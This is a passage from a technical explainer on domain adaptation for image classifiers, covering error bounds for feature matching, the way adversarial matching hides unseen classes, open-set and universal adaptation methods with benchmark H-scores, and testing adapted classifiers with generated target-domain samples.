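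The lower limit on error is smaller when the two feature distributions match only partially. If d is the total variation distance between them, the shares of positive answers can differ by up to d, so in this example the errors add up to at least 0.4 − d.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general lower bound of this kind on the combined error of any method that learns matched features when class shares differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" in this situation. That is fair for exact matching, but the bound in the example above is only 0.02 if class shares differ by two percentage points. Matching can also fail when class shares are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct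 a failure in which the inputs belonging to each class change between domains, and matching can also swap two classes, as it could with the 0s and 1s in ADDA.

Much of the work on matching features takes its inspiration from an upper bound. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every classifier h in a family H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

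Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target error rates. The term d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree in the source domain and how often they disagree in the target domain. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. The theorem applies to two classes, and estimating d(S, T) from data requires independent samples and a family H of limited complexity.

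A developer can measure ε_S with source labels and estimate d(S, T) with unlabelled images, but measuring λ requires target labels. In the example with 50% and 90% positives, matching the features reduces d(S, T) to zero, but λ is then at least 0.4. Adaptation can therefore reduce both terms that the developer can check while increasing λ.

The bound is also too loose to certify a real network. Its finite-sample version adds an estimation term that depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many labelling patterns the family can fit. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million unlabelled images from each domain and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 0.68. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, explain that the bound doesn't carry over directly to object detectors, because adaptation changes which regions of an image a detector classifies.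 They also report that matching features without regard to class can hurt detectors when class shares differ, as when one city has more pedestrians than another.

### How matching hides unseen classes

An unseen class is an extreme difference in class shares, since the class makes up 0% of the source. If all target features match the source features, those of the unseen class must resemble the features of known classes. The argument about average confidence then gives a limit on how uncertain the classifier can be. Let α be the share of target inputs from unseen classes and c the average confidence on the source. Confidence on the known classes can't exceed 1, so

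average confidence on unseen classes ≥ (c − (1 − α)) / α

With c = 0.95, this limit is 0.75 if unseen classes make up 20% of the target and 0.90 if they make up half. If they make up 5% or less, the formula gives no useful limit, though confidence may still be high.

Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, tested this with digits. The source had labelled examples of 0 to 4, and the unlabelled target had all ten digits. As baselines, they trained open-set support vector machines, which reject inputs that don't fit any known class well, on features from an unadapted network and from one with adversarial matching. The table shows the share of known digits classified correctly and the share of unseen digits rejected. The last two columns are averages over SVHN to MNIST, MNIST to USPS, and USPS to MNIST.

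| Method | SVHN to MNIST, known | SVHN to MNIST, unseen | Average, known | Average, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.1% | 10.5% | 57.7% | 65.7% |
| Adversarial matching | 75.3% | 0.7% | 69.4% | 15.3% |
| Saito and colleagues' method | 59.1% | 82.3% | 81.7% | 85.9% |

Matching improved accuracy on the known digits by 12 percentage points but made the unseen ones almost impossible to reject. A developer who tested only on known digits would have missed this problem.

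The harm from matching depends on the network. When Saito and colleagues adapted between sources of office photographs using features from AlexNet, a 2012 network, matching lowered average accuracy on known classes from 37.1% to 22.7%. With features from the stronger VGGNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 63.5% to 64.5%. Good pretrained features may already separate the unseen classes well enough that matching does little damage, but this is only one comparison, and both networks are old.

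### Methods that allow for unseen classes

Saito and colleagues' method gives the classifier an extra answer, "unknown". For each target image, the classifier learns to give this answer a probability of 0.5, while the encoder learns to move the probability away from 0.5. If p is the current probability of "unknown", the adversarial loss is

L = −0.5 · log p − 0.5 · log(1 − p)

The classifier minimises L and the encoder maximises it. The slope of L with respect to the raw score for "unknown" is p − 0.5, so the encoder raises p if it is above 0.5 and lowers it if it is below. Images that look somewhat unfamiliar therefore move towards "unknown", and the others towards the known classes. Replacing 0.5 with 1 gives ordinary matching, because the encoder can then only lower p.

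An image that starts on the wrong side of 0.5 will probably move further in the wrong direction. On VisDA, with six kinds of vehicle as known classes, the method rejected 89.7% of images from unseen classes, compared with 38.0% without adaptation. The classifier mislabelled some pictures of people and horses as motorcycles. Saito and colleagues suggest this was because many motorcycle pictures include a rider.

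Open-set adaptation assumes that every source class also occurs in the target. Universal adaptation drops this assumption, so either domain may have classes of its own. Researchers usually score it with the H-score, the harmonic mean of average accuracy a on known classes and accuracy b on unseen ones:

H = 2ab / (a + b)

On SVHN to MNIST, the H-score would be 1.4% for adversarial matching and 68.8% for Saito and colleagues' method. Adversarial matching is more accurate on known digits, but its H-score would be low because it misses almost every unseen digit.

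Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt via Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering*, propose ABC, a method for adapting a trained classifier when its source data are no longer available. ABC first finds target images whose features are close to those the classifier associates with a known class. It then clusters the rest, letting the data determine the number of clusters. Each cluster may join a known class or become a new one, so unseen classes such as foxes and badgers can form separate groups instead of sharing the label "unknown". ABC then retrains the network to bring images closer to the centres of their clusters and to give similar predictions for neighbouring images.

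On Office-Home, with 10 shared classes, 5 found only in the source and 50 found only in the target, the average H-scores were:

| Method | Uses source data | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT-O | No | 54.5% | 39.0% |
| GLC | No | 73.6% | 58.9% |
| ABC | No | 72.9% | 70.4% |

Among methods that use source data, UAN (2019) scored 56.6% and GATE (2022) scored 75.6%. The best-epoch figures depend on choosing the stopping point with target labels, which a developer doing unsupervised adaptation doesn't have. Final-epoch scores are therefore more realistic, and ABC's advantage over GLC on them is large. When adapting from art to clip art, GLC scored 53.8% at its best epoch but 10.6% at its final one. On VisDA, however, GLC still scored higher than ABC, 63.7% to 59.4%.

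The H-score doesn't measure confidence. If a method rejects 80% of inputs from unseen classes, a confidence threshold can catch the other 20% only if the method assigns them low confidence, and it may assign them confidence near 1. These methods therefore need a separate test of the confidence they assign to their remaining mistakes.

### When adaptation is worthwhile

Poorer calibration is often acceptable if accuracy improves. If a person reviews every answer, or the system uses only the predicted class, overconfidence matters less than the number of mistakes. If the system acts on confident answers, the developer can label a few hundred target images, recalibrate the adapted classifier and check the share of confident errors before deciding whether to use it. Self-training now often improves both the accuracy and the calibration of segmentation networks.

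The case for adaptation is weaker when the classes or their proportions may have changed and nobody has examined the target data. Newer adaptation methods still require that examination, because Penso and Goldberger report that they are only slightly more accurate on the target than the methods they tested, and still much less accurate there than on the source.

### What a generator of the target domain could reveal

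Random samples from a generator of the target domain, labeled by people, can reveal overconfidence after adaptation and unseen classes that the adapted classifier assigns to known ones. If unseen classes make up half of the target and the target features match the source features, the average confidence on unseen classes will be about 0.90 or more, so even a small random sample will contain many of these mistakes. Searching the generator for samples that the classifier labels with a chosen high confidence can then show which known classes the unseen ones are mistaken for.

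Testing a classifier on unseen classes this way requires a generator that produces examples of them. A GAN trained on unlabelled target images may leave out rare classes, and a tester using a renderer or a prompted image model has to think of each class first.

A generator that produces every class equally often can hide errors caused by a difference in class shares between source and target. In the example with 90% positives in the target, suppose the adapted classifier labels 50% of inputs as positive and never mislabels a negative. It gets 40 of every 90 positives wrong, so its target error is 40%. On a generated test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, its error would be only 22%. The tester can correct this by weighting each class's error rate by its true share, estimated from labelled target images.

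A generator's flaws can also change the adapted classifier's confidence. The tester can check for this by comparing the classifier's confidence on generated images with its confidence on real, unlabelled target images. A clear difference means that the generated images are a poor substitute for real ones when testing this classifier. Similar confidence is weaker evidence that they are a good substitute, because matched features can produce the same confidences at very different levels of accuracy.
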